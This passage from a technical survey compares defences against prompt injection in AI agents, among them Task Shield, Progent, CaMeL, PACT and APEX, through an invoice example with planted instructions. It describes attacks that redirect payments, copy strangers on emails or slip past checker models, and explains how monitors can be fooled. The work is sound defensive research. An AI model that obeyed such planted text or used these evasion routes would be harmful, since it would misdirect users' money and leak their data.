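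Later comparisons don't always test the whole system. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes Task Shield as a check on proposed tool calls only. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a recent version of LlamaFirewall and found that it changed nothing in any of 12 matched runs, but the setup used PromptGuard without AlignmentCheck, so the result doesn't show whether AlignmentCheck works.

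A check can also be too broad to catch a bad argument. *MAS-Guard* (2026) presents a checker that tests whether a tool call advances the user's task, and flags the call only if there is a clear mismatch, the user didn't request the action, or the user rejected it. By design, it doesn't check whether the arguments are correct or whether the data may be sent to its destination. It would probably allow the email with the stranger copied in, so a developer would need a separate control on recipients.

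The developer also has to choose a model for the checker. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues used the same model for Task Shield as for the agent. This is convenient, but text that misleads the agent may be more likely to mislead the checker too. A different, less capable model can still help. In the Slack suite, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent succeeded 92% of the time, and Task Shield running on the older GPT-3.5-turbo reduced this to 5%.

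AlignmentCheck uses a separate model. According to Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, using AlignmentCheck requires an access key for Together, a company that hosts models. The user's request and the record of the agent's actions would then go to an outside company, which may be a problem for an agent that handles invoices.

Small models miss many injections even when they are given the user's request. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by giving them the request and asking them to find injections in tool outputs, which is similar to part of what Task Shield does. When set to wrongly flag 1% of clean outputs, they caught 54% to 78% of the injections, depending on the model and benchmark. The best specialised detectors did better. The study used only one prompt for these models, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

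The same study also gave the user's request to a small classifier that detects injections. Its false alarm rate on clean tool outputs rose from 4% to 70% on one benchmark and from 11% to 26% on another. Giving a checker the task is useful only if the checker can work out how the text relates to it.

The last choice is what to do when the checker flags something. In the LlamaFirewall design, a flag from AlignmentCheck halts the agent. Task Shield stops only the flagged call and lets the agent continue with feedback on what was wrong, so false alarms do far less harm. Ji and colleagues found that Task Shield had a false positive rate of 75% on AgentDojo's workspace tasks when there was no attack. The agent still completed 75% of those tasks, the same share as without Task Shield, because it could revise its action and continue.

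A stricter response to flags can greatly reduce utility. *Influence Is Not Authority* tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that cancels the pending tool use whenever it raises a flag, on 200 inputs. The attack success rate fell from 16% to 0%, but utility fell from 60% to 28%. AgentWatcher also decides what to flag in a different way from Task Shield, so the response to a flag may not explain the whole difference.

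Feedback also gives an agent that is still under the attacker's influence another attempt, and each attempt is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. With Task Shield, an attack succeeds if the agent responds to the feedback by rewriting the call so that it scores above 0, for example by adding Dana to an email meant for the stranger.

### The checker can be fooled too

Both teams acknowledge that an attack can also fool the language model doing the checking. Jia and colleagues listed "susceptibility to adaptive attacks" as a limitation in the first version of their paper. In the final version, they explain that Task Shield may fail to extract an instruction, or may score it wrongly, if the model is weak or an attacker probes it. It could then miss an attack or block a legitimate action. They add that attackers could use the same alignment check to test whether their instructions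 would escape detection. Their experiments, which they describe as a proof of concept, cover only GPT models on one benchmark.

Task Shield is exposed to this because its model reads a large part of the conversation, including text from tools. The model needs that context. If the user asks the agent to pay Alice, the model can't check whether the account number is hers without the contact list. Its prompt includes a warning that information from tools may not be trustworthy, but the agent gets similar warnings and attacks still succeed.

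Ji and colleagues exploited this weakness with an attack that addressed the checker and the agent separately. It raised the attack success rate against Task Shield from 2.1% to 5.4%.

Chennabasappa and colleagues try to reduce the risk by keeping tool outputs away from AlignmentCheck, which instead receives the agent's reasoning and actions. PromptGuard can scan these for known attack patterns first. This makes an attack harder, but the attacker's words can still reach the checker if the agent repeats them. In the shopping example, the agent's reasoning contained the false claim that the user had changed their request. The checker rejected this claim but might have accepted a subtler one.

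Hiding tool outputs from the checker also removes evidence it may need. If the user asks the agent to "do the items on my to-do list", the checker would see the agent paying an electricity bill but not the list that includes the payment. It would have to rely on the agent's account of the list, and an attacker would try to corrupt that account.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a checker, Provenance-Guard, that splits the decision into stages. In one stage, the language model doesn't see the action the agent has proposed, so it can't invent a justification for it the way AlignmentCheck did when the agent tried to create an account. The model can still misread the context it does receive, and an attacker may have written part of that context.

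## Fixing the permitted actions before untrusted content is read

An attacker's text can fool any checker that reads it, so some defences decide which actions to permit before the agent reads any untrusted content. A language model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then lists the actions the task needs. Once the agent starts work, software compares each tool call with this list, and nothing the agent reads can change it.

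Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compare this to a careful conventional program that uses its command line to work out which privileges it needs, drops the rest, and only then opens data from the network. The protection works only if the request really comes from the user and the tool descriptions are accurate. The model may still misread the request and write bad rules, but the attacker cannot cause that mistake.

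### Lists of permitted tools

The simplest version is AgentDojo's tool filter, which limits the agent to the tools the model chose in advance. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, it stops most attacks because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. GPT-4o also completed more user tasks under attack with the filter (56%) than without it (50%).

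For the invoice, the list would contain the file reader and the email tool. The agent couldn't make the added payment, but it could still email anyone. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out a weakness that their benchmark doesn't test. If the user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, planted text can tell the agent to wait for a task that allows the tool the attack needs. An instruction in today's invoice could then take effect tomorrow, when the user asks the agent to pay a different bill.

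Tiffany and colleagues measured how many attacks a tool list can block by itself. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Lists written by four recent models ruled out 83% to 87% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools, a list ruled out only 32% of 212 attacks. A low figure was expected because the team had written the attackers' goals for Toolathlon to use the tools that each task needs, but a real attacker would choose goals the same way.

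### Reference plans

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, fix the arguments as well as the tools. A separate planner, which sees only the request and the tool definitions, writes a reference set of complete calls. What happens to a call that the agent proposes depends on how well it matches the set:

- If the call is identical to one in the set, it runs.
- If its tool isn't in the set, PlanGuard blocks it.
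- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a language model called the intent verifier decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" for "last_week".

Gong and Deng tested this defence on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2. They instructed the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the results would reflect the defence and not the model's own resistance to injected commands. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but its false positive rate was 27% on one half of the benchmark and 38% on the other. Adding the intent verifier reduced these rates to 1% and 3%.

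The perfect score is weak evidence about harder cases. InjecAgent has 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, so most of its attacks probably resemble the added payment, where the choice of tool reveals the attack. The email to Dana is a harder case because the planner can't predict what the summary will contain. Even the legitimate email won't match the reference set, so the intent verifier has to decide whether to allow it.

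The verifier also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which planted text may have influenced. Gong and Deng consider the verifier hard to attack, partly because a stray prompt in a structured field such as a date or an account number would usually fail a format check. The body of an email has no such format to check. They also acknowledge that if the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that a payment is expected but has nothing to check its details against.

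### A graph of expected calls

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the plan contain blanks. Its planner draws a graph in which each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one call to another means the second needs the first one's result. For the invoice, the graph would have a node for reading the file, with an arrow to a node for emailing Dana. The email's body would be marked as unknown.

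The agent works through the graph in order and fills in the blanks from earlier results. It can add calls that only read, because agents often discover partway through that they need to look something up, but it can't add calls that change anything, such as a payment.

An attacker can still target the blanks in the planned calls. If the user asked for a payment and left the account number to be looked up, planted text might supply the attacker's number. When the model fills in a blank, IPIGuard prompts it to turn any instruction in the tool output into a separate new call and leave the planned call unchanged. The software never runs the new call, but returns a fake result as though it had succeeded. The model then treats the instruction as dealt with and completes the planned call as the user intended. An and colleagues chose this approach because models are trained to follow instructions,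 so it is easier to get them to act on one harmlessly than to ignore it.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, IPIGuard reduced the average success rate of four static attacks from 13.2% to 0.7%. Benign utility fell only slightly, from 68.0% to 67.0%.

An and colleagues also removed the extra parts to see what each contributed. Against the strongest of the four attacks, which succeeded 27% of the time on the undefended agent, the graph alone reduced the rate to 3.2%, but benign utility was only 53%. Allowing extra read-only calls raised utility to 65% and the attack success rate to 4.8%. An and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success to events they consider harmless but AgentDojo counts as successful attacks, such as visiting a website the attacker named. Such visits can do harm, though, because the address the agent requests can carry private data to the site's owner.

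### Machine-enforced rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses the permissions as rules that an ordinary program can enforce. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A condition can require an exact value, a number within a range, a member of a list or text that fits a pattern. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and the tool definitions. An organisation can add its own fixed rules, and the model's rules can't allow anything these forbid.

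For each call, the program applies the forbid rules first and then the allow rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. After a block, the agent by default receives the reason and a reminder of the user's task, and continues working. A rule can instead make the program end the run or ask the user what to do. This check does not use a language model, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

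Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility changed little on either benchmark. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attack goals that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks too.

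The main results come from runs in which the model could change the rules as it worked. With only the initial rules, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%, so most of the protection was in place before the agent read any untrusted content.

### A rule set for the invoice

For the request to summarise the invoice and email the summary to Dana, a plausible set of rules in this style would be:

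```
allow read_file   when path = the invoice the user named
allow send_email  when to = [Dana's address]
                  and cc = [] and bcc = []
                  and attachments = []
block everything else
```

The added payment fails because no rule allows the payment tool. A separate email to the stranger fails the condition on the "to" field, and an email to Dana that copies the stranger fails the condition on "cc". The rules block this last email, which Task Shield might allow, only if they cover every field that can hold a recipient. A condition restricts only the argument it names, so a rule that covered "to" but not "cc" would allow the copy.

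The rules don't block the false total because they place no condition on the email's body. It's hard to see what condition they could set before anyone has read the invoice.

The four defences compare as follows:

| What the defence fixes in advance | Added payment | Copy to a stranger | False total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names (tool filter) | Stopped | Gets through | Gets through |
| Complete calls (PlanGuard) | Stopped | Intent verifier decides | Intent verifier decides |
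| Graph of calls (IPIGuard) | Stopped | Stopped as a separate email. As a copy of Dana's email, stopped only if the plan fixes the copy field | Probably gets through |
| Rules on arguments (Progent, with the rules above) | Stopped | Stopped | Gets through |

### Tasks that need reading before planning

The rules above include Dana's address, but the user gave only a name. Unless the model has the address from a trusted record when it writes the rules, the agent has to look it up. The correct rule then depends on the result, so even this small task can't be planned completely in advance.

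In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) give examples where more is missing. In one, taken from AgentDojo, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and says that the details are in a message from Bob. The agent knows the steps but not the colleague's username or channels. In another, the agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the address it planned to use has been retired. An agent that can't revise its plan will repeat the same failed call. In a third, a developer asks the agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and fix it. The files the agent needs depend on the error log, and each fix may reveal another fault.

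Xiang and colleagues argue that a plan can't include a branch for every possible error, because nobody can list all the errors beforehand. They also argue that if a plan does include branches for errors, an attacker who can cause a particular error can choose which branch the agent takes.

Researchers disagree about whether a defence should support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. An and colleagues argue that users shouldn't tell an agent to act on whatever a document contains, because an injected instruction then appears to match the user's goal. IPIGuard therefore does not add actions from a to-do list, which loses it some utility on AgentDojo's workspace tasks. Xiang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent must be able to change its plan, and that its permissions must change with the plan. Refusing these tasks is reasonable for an agent that handles only invoices,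 but it would rule out most debugging.

According to Xiang and colleagues, AgentDojo makes fixed plans look better than they are, since only 6 of its 97 user tasks require a change of plan or permissions. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a similar benchmark in which every user task is meant to require the agent to plan as it goes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested seven defences on AgentDyn, including their own, and all performed poorly. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance and tracks where each value comes from, completed no tasks.

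### Updating the rules during a run

DRIFT, a defence by Li and colleagues, starts with a fixed plan but can let the agent depart from it. A planner that sees only the user's request writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of requirements for each call's arguments. If the agent then proposes a call outside the sequence, DRIFT allows it if the tool only reads data. If the tool can change data or contact somebody else, a language model called the validator judges whether the call fits the user's original intent. If it does, DRIFT runs the call and adds it to the plan. Otherwise, DRIFT asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the tests.

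A third component, the isolator, is a language model that looks through each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request. Software removes those instructions before the agent reads the result.

Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent and tested it on AgentDojo with a static attack:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
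|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan with updates | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan with updates, and the isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped almost all the attacks but reduced the agent's benign utility by about a third, mainly because of failures on longer tasks. Fixed and updated plans did about equally well on tasks of one or two steps, but the fixed plan's success rate dropped sharply on tasks of three or more. Updating the plan recovered most of the lost utility but more than doubled the attack success rate.

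The rate is higher because plan updates let planted text get an extra action approved, which a fixed plan prevents. The text can do this by making the action look relevant to the validator, much as AlignmentCheck accepted a new account that might give access to useful data. A wrongly approved call then becomes part of the plan, so the mistake can last. And since DRIFT always allows reading, an attacker can send the agent to private files or to pages with more planted text.

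The isolator more than made up for the difference in this test, but it reads the attacker's text directly. Li and colleagues attacked it with messages written to convince it that there was nothing to remove, and with an automated method that refines such messages. The overall attack success rate rose only to about 2%. They regard the isolator as the only part of DRIFT that an attacker can target. Xiang and colleagues disagree, arguing that an attacker might mislead the validator by influencing the course of the run. The tests were aimed at the isolator, so they don't show whether this would work.

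Progent puts a stricter control on updates. After a tool call, a language model first decides whether the result could matter for the rules, without seeing the result. If it could, the model reads the result and proposes a new set of rules, P′, to replace the current set, P. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that P allows. The update is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. Otherwise it is an expansion. A solver, which is a program that reasons about logical formulas, determines which one it is by establishing whether there is any call that P′ allows and P does not. Narrowings take effect automatically, and expansions need approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink.

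Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a delegated task. A user asks the agent to do what Alice's email says, so the initial rules allow only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. The new rules add three tools, which is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack name, the rules narrow to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to add the email tool, the solver detects another expansion.

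But the solver can't distinguish the first expansion, which was legitimate, from the second, which was an attack. Both began with text in an email. The model that proposes the new rules has read that text, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial text in a tool result may lead the model to relax the constraints. Whoever approves the expansions has to identify and reject the malicious ones.

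In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore shows that the model rarely proposed harmful rules, and doesn't depend on the solver's guarantee. Three adaptive attacks on the update step raised the rate only slightly. Denying all expansions was safer than approving them all, but the agent could then never finish Alice's to-dos. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, though they assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness.

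Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that requiring approval for expansions would be little trouble. The figure would probably be higher in open-ended work, because few AgentDojo tasks require new permissions.

Narrowing the rules can also do harm. Suppose the rules let the agent message anyone until it has looked up the recipient. Planted text might lead the model to narrow the rules so that the agent can message only the attacker. This grants no new permission, because the agent could already message the attacker, but it blocks the message the user asked for.

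Xiang and colleagues propose keeping raw text away from the model that judges an update, and giving it only a structured record of the run and the proposed change. They also suggest having the agent predict, before it opens a source, whether that source should contain instructions. For example, the agent would expect instructions in a software installation guide but not in an invoice, so the system could reject any instruction found in an invoice.

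### Deciding in advance which sources can add permissions

Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues developed at Google, builds a similar decision into the rules themselves. A policy describes permitted sequences of calls, and a condition on one call can refer to the results of earlier ones. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must read the list of invoices first, can pay only Acme, and can pay only the amount the invoice gives. Similarly, a rule for the email to Dana could require the address that the contact list returns for her name. The rule stays fixed while the value is filled in later. (*APEX* also leaves values open in a contract that it never changes.)

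If the user asks for the tasks on a to-do list, the initial policy allows the agent to fetch that list and leaves a hole for rules covering the tasks on it. Once the agent has the list, the model that wrote the policy reads the list and fills the hole. A web page that the agent visits during one of those tasks can't add rules to the policy unless the user also delegated decisions to that page. The request about the invoice delegates no decisions, so its policy should have no hole that the attacker could fill.

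Fixing the permitted actions in advance doesn't protect a task list that the user tells the agent to follow. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who delegates tasks to a page has in effect made the page part of the request, and that anyone who can edit the list can add a malicious task. In their security tests, they assumed that a hole left in the permitted actions would allow every possible call if it was filled from content the attacker had touched.

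Even when the agent was completely hijacked, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon they ruled out 65%, twice as many as the tool list did. Depending on the model, the agent completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. Some tasks failed because the rules were written without access to the data. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

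Some of the Toolathlon goals resemble the false invoice total. In one, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. Sapien can add a narrow check for such cases, using a language model to test whether the outgoing summary is faithful to its source. The security tests assumed that the attacker could always fool this check. With the invoice, the attacker might not need to fool it, because a summary that repeats a false total from the page is faithful to the page.

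## Checking where each argument of an action comes from

An agent that has permission to send email can still send it to the wrong person. The user named Dana without giving her address, so a rule can't specify the address in advance, but it can require the address to come from the user's contact list rather than the invoice. Several defences therefore check where each argument came from before a call runs.

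Software labels each value with its source when the value enters the run, so an attacker can't change the label by rewording the planted text. Any value the agent derives from others inherits their labels, so a summary of an invoice still counts as coming from the invoice. Before a call runs, the software checks the labels on its arguments against a rule, such as one that forbids taking a recipient from an invoice.

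Keeping the labels attached is the hard part, because a language model reads its whole prompt before writing an argument, and nothing in the argument shows which part of the prompt it came from.

### CaMeL

CaMeL avoids this problem by having a program, not a model, pass values from one call to the next. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025). It builds on a two-model pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model with no tools reads that content and can only return values.

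*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the CaMeL team found in this pattern. An attacker who fools the quarantined model can't choose which tools run, but can choose the values the model returns. If the model's job is to find Dana's address in old emails, planted text can make it return a stranger's address, and the agent, following its plan, then sends the summary there.

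CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this invoice", invoice)
emails  = search_emails("Dana")
address = quarantined_model("Find Dana's email address", emails)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which variables came from which others. Each value carries labels that record its sources and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. At every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the arguments with their labels and allows or denies the call.

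No line of the program makes a payment or copies anyone in, so the attacker can't add either. The attacker may still be able to change the address the email goes to. Both the address and the summary come from untrusted text, but a policy can accept such text in the body of an email and refuse it as a recipient. In Willison's account, the system sends an email to a known, trusted address immediately and can ask the user to approve any other address.

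### What CaMeL's guarantee covers

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee is that the run always follows a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of an "if" statement runs, but it can't add a branch. The arguments are only as safe as the policies somebody has written to protect them.

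*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 banking attacks, the attacker needs a call that the program for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program first is generally enough to stop these attacks. The other 47 could succeed through calls the program already makes.

They also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. When there was no attack, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks with the policies off, but only 37.5% with either model once they were on, because the policies also blocked much of what the users wanted. Even with the policies off, the attacker succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed runs, so this benchmark shows how much the policies reduce task completion more clearly than how well they stop attacks.

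CaMeL doesn't catch the false total, because its labels record only that the summary came from the invoice, as it was supposed to. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final text, so a planted instruction could end up in a summary and mislead its reader.

The labels can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted after the program inserted it into fixed text, which is a serious mistake for a check on recipients. They also found ways for private data to leak. For example, CaMeL labels a variable when the program assigns it a value, so it can miss what the program reveals by skipping an assignment. An attacker can't write the program, so exploiting such a leak depends on the privileged model producing suitable code. Still, CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Garby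 and colleagues designed their own language for agents partly so that they could prove this about it, and their proofs have been checked by computer.

Another limit is that each policy checks a single call when the program reaches it, so it can't easily express a requirement about the whole run, such as closing every incident ticket the agent opens. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks whether the program meets such requirements before any tool runs.

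The guarantee can fail altogether when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator directed one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send messages. The user wanted a summary sent to Julie on Slack, but text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted text and wrote a program that included an extra email.

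Their fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it without policies on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with the fix. On a second benchmark, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, so agents complete fewer tasks when the whole program is planned in advance, even without policies. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which suggests that better planners will reduce it.

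### Giving each argument a role

A rule that kept all untrusted data out of emails would stop the agent from sending Dana a summary. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use two emails to show why a monitor must check each argument separately. In the first email, the user supplies the recipient and a web page supplies the body. In the second, the web page supplies both. A monitor that judges the whole call by whether any argument is untrusted must either block the first email or allow the second.

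The monitor PACT gives every argument of every tool a role. Recipients, web addresses and file paths are targets, while summaries and message bodies are content. The other roles cover commands, credentials, arguments that select an object, and settings that change how a tool behaves. PACT also gives every value one of four trust levels, from highest to lowest: trusted, user, tool output and external. By default, content can have any trust level, but a target must have the user level or higher.

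When the agent combines two values, PACT keeps all their sources and the lower of their trust levels:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩

Here O is a value's set of sources and τ is its trust level. (The full rule also carries forward any conditions the value still has to meet.) An address from the invoice therefore stays untrusted even after the agent passes it through several other tools.

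PACT needs both the roles and the record of sources from earlier steps. In controlled scenarios where Fan and colleagues supplied the correct labels, it allowed all the legitimate calls and blocked all the attacks. It allowed only 40% of the legitimate calls without the roles, and blocked only 80% of the attacks without the earlier sources.

If the contact list has the default level, though, PACT blocks the email to Dana as well as the one to the stranger. By default, a result from one of the user's own tools ranks as tool output, which is below the user level that a recipient needs. The developer has to give the contact list a higher level or set up a trusted procedure, such as a confirmation step, that can certify an address for use as a recipient.

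PACT works with ordinary agents, which write their arguments freely, so it has to infer where each value came from. It first checks whether the value is an exact copy of text in the user's message or an earlier tool result, then whether it is a recognisable transformation of such text. It asks a language model about some of the remaining cases. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time. *AGATE* (2026), which describes another provenance check, reports difficulty with rewritten arguments and with legitimate reuse of content. If Dana's address appears both in the contact list and on the invoice, for example, matching the text can't show which copy the agent used.

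Fan and colleagues tested the automatic version on AgentDojo. With the three strongest of their five models, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38% to 46% of the user tasks, compared with 29% to 31% for CaMeL and 46% to 60% for undefended agents. The undefended agents already resisted 89% to 96% of the attacks, so the test gives more evidence about utility than about security.

They say CaMeL's utility is lower because it gives one verdict per call. That doesn't fit the other accounts of CaMeL, in which a policy can treat the recipient and the body differently. The controlled comparison behind this claim also used their own reimplementation of CaMeL's mechanism, so it is weak evidence about CaMeL itself.

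### APEX's authorisation contract

PACT sets rules for each tool, and they stay the same from task to task. Once a developer has marked the contact list as trusted, PACT would let the agent email anyone on it, including the wrong colleague. APEX writes an authorisation contract for each task, so it can require the agent to use the address in Dana's entry.

A language model compiles the contract from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *APEX*, the contract consists of linked clauses of four types:

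- An Acquire clause gets a value by calling a particular tool.
- A Derive clause states how a value must relate to earlier ones, and accepts any value that fits.
- A Conditional clause computes a value with a fixed operation, such as adding two amounts or selecting a matching record.
- An Effect clause names a permitted action and says where each of its arguments must come from.

A contract for the invoice could look like this:

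| Clause | Type | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acquire | Read the invoice the user named |
| 2 | Acquire | Fetch the contact list |
| 3 | Conditional | Take the email address from the entry named "Dana" |
| 4 | Derive | Summarise the text from clause 1 |
| 5 | Effect | Send an email, with "to" from clause 3 and "body" from clause 4 |

The values aren't fixed until the agent has called the tools. APEX keeps a receipt for each call, recording what the agent requested and what the tool returned. An attacker may have written the returned content, so a receipt is evidence of what the tool returned but doesn't authorise anything.

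When the agent proposes an email to Dana, a component called WRAP finds clause 5 and traces the "to" argument back through clause 3 to clause 2. It then works forwards, taking the contact list from the receipt, selecting Dana's entry and extracting the address. The agent's proposed address matches, so this argument passes.

Now suppose the invoice has led the agent to put the stranger's address in the "to" field. WRAP repeats the calculation and gets Dana's address again, which doesn't match, so it rejects the email. The stranger's address does appear in a receipt, the one for the invoice, but the only path from the invoice leads to the body. If the agent writes to Dana and copies in the stranger, WRAP rejects that too, because clause 5 doesn't mention a copy field. In symbols, WRAP accepts a proposed action e only if some Effect clause c for the same action satisfies

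Kₑ ⊆ K_c, and vₖ ∈ Jₖ for every k in Kₑ

where Kₑ is the set of arguments in the proposal, K_c is the set of arguments in the clause, vₖ is the value proposed for argument k, and Jₖ is the set of values the contract permits there.

*APEX* traces a case from AgentDojo that works the same way. A user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a notice from the landlord, and an attacker has added text to the notice that redirects the payment. The contract takes only the size of the increase from the notice and everything else from the existing payment. The agent proposed a payment with the right amount but the attacker's account number, and WRAP rejected the payment. If the attacker had changed the size of the increase instead, the payment would have satisfied the contract.

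In WRAP, scripts handle the exact calculations, but a language model decides which piece of evidence satisfies a Derive clause, for example which number in the notice is the rent increase. The scripts list the candidates and check the result, so the model can't bring in a value from outside the permitted source, though it can still pick the wrong value from within that source.

### Marker values

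A Derive clause can be broad enough to allow a harmful action. In another case from *APEX*, a user asks for a login program, but an attacker has tampered with the coding guide that the agent consults, so the agent adds a hidden administrator account. WRAP does not reject this because the user asked for a login program, and the program with the hidden account still fits that description.

A second component, PLANT, catches this by altering what the agent reads. Before the agent saw the guide, PLANT replaced the planted username and password with random marker values created for that run. The user's task didn't require either value, so when the markers appeared in the agent's code, they showed that the agent had used unauthorised information, and APEX stopped the file from being written.

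PLANT can replace a stranger's address on the invoice with a meaningless marker, as long as the summary doesn't need that address. An agent that obeys the planted text would then propose an email to the marker. PLANT can also add a fake item to a list, or leave a decoy file that no legitimate step would open.

PLANT never places a marker on a value the task needs, because that would spoil the user's result. It can't mark the invoice total, so the false total gets past PLANT as well as WRAP. PLANT used about one in six of the possible placements it considered, and it placed at least one marker in 80% of the attacked cases. No marker caused a user task to fail in those cases.

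### Repair, replan or abort

After a rejection, APEX first tries to repair the action by recalculating its arguments from the contract. In the rent case, it replaced the attacker's account with the one from the existing payment, and the corrected update went through. Repair works only when scripts can rebuild every argument and exactly one version passes the check. Scripts probably couldn't rebuild a free-text summary, so the invoice email would need the next option.

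That option is to replan, which means starting a fresh agent with the user's task, the evidence that is still valid and a record of what the first agent has already done. The new agent doesn't inherit the conversation that contained the planted text. If a marker has turned up, APEX always skips repair and replans, because it first has to discard the evidence the marker came from. If the same conflict occurs again, APEX aborts that part of the task. The contract stays the same throughout, and every new proposal goes through the same checks.

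### APEX's results

APEX's developers tested it on six benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both the agent and the defence. Two benchmarks attack through tool results. Two involve MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a shared protocol, and two involve skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. The figures below come from the attacked runs:

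| Benchmark | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, APEX | Utility under attack, undefended | Utility under attack, APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (tools) | 17.0% | 0% | 73.8% | 80.3% |
| Agent Security Bench (tools) | 59.8% | 0% | 71.2% | 85.1% |
| MCPTox (MCP servers) | 36.2% | 0% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| MSB (MCP servers) | 48.7% | 0% | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| SkillInject (skills) | 28.9% | 0.56% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
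| SCR-Bench (skills) | 86.2% | 0% | 91.5% | 99.9% |

Utility rose on five of the six because an agent that APEX stops from doing the attacker's task can still finish the user's. Without an attack, APEX lowered utility only slightly, for example from 88.7% to 86.6% on AgentDojo.

The 0.56% is one case out of 180. The user wanted a report on economic data, and an attacker had planted an instruction in a skill to slant the report in favour of one country. The contract authorised the report, and no marker can track the word choice and emphasis that make up a slant. APEX doesn't claim to prevent harm that falls within what the task allows.

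The developers also ran adaptive attacks on parts of five of the benchmarks, and none succeeded against APEX. The attacker had at most five rounds to revise each attack and might do better with more. There is no adaptive result for AgentDojo, where revising the attacks barely improved them.

Removing one part at a time shows that the parts matter for different attacks:

| Version | Agent Security Bench | MCPTox | SkillInject |
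|---|---|---|---|
| Full APEX | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Without PLANT | 0% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Without WRAP | 57.6% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
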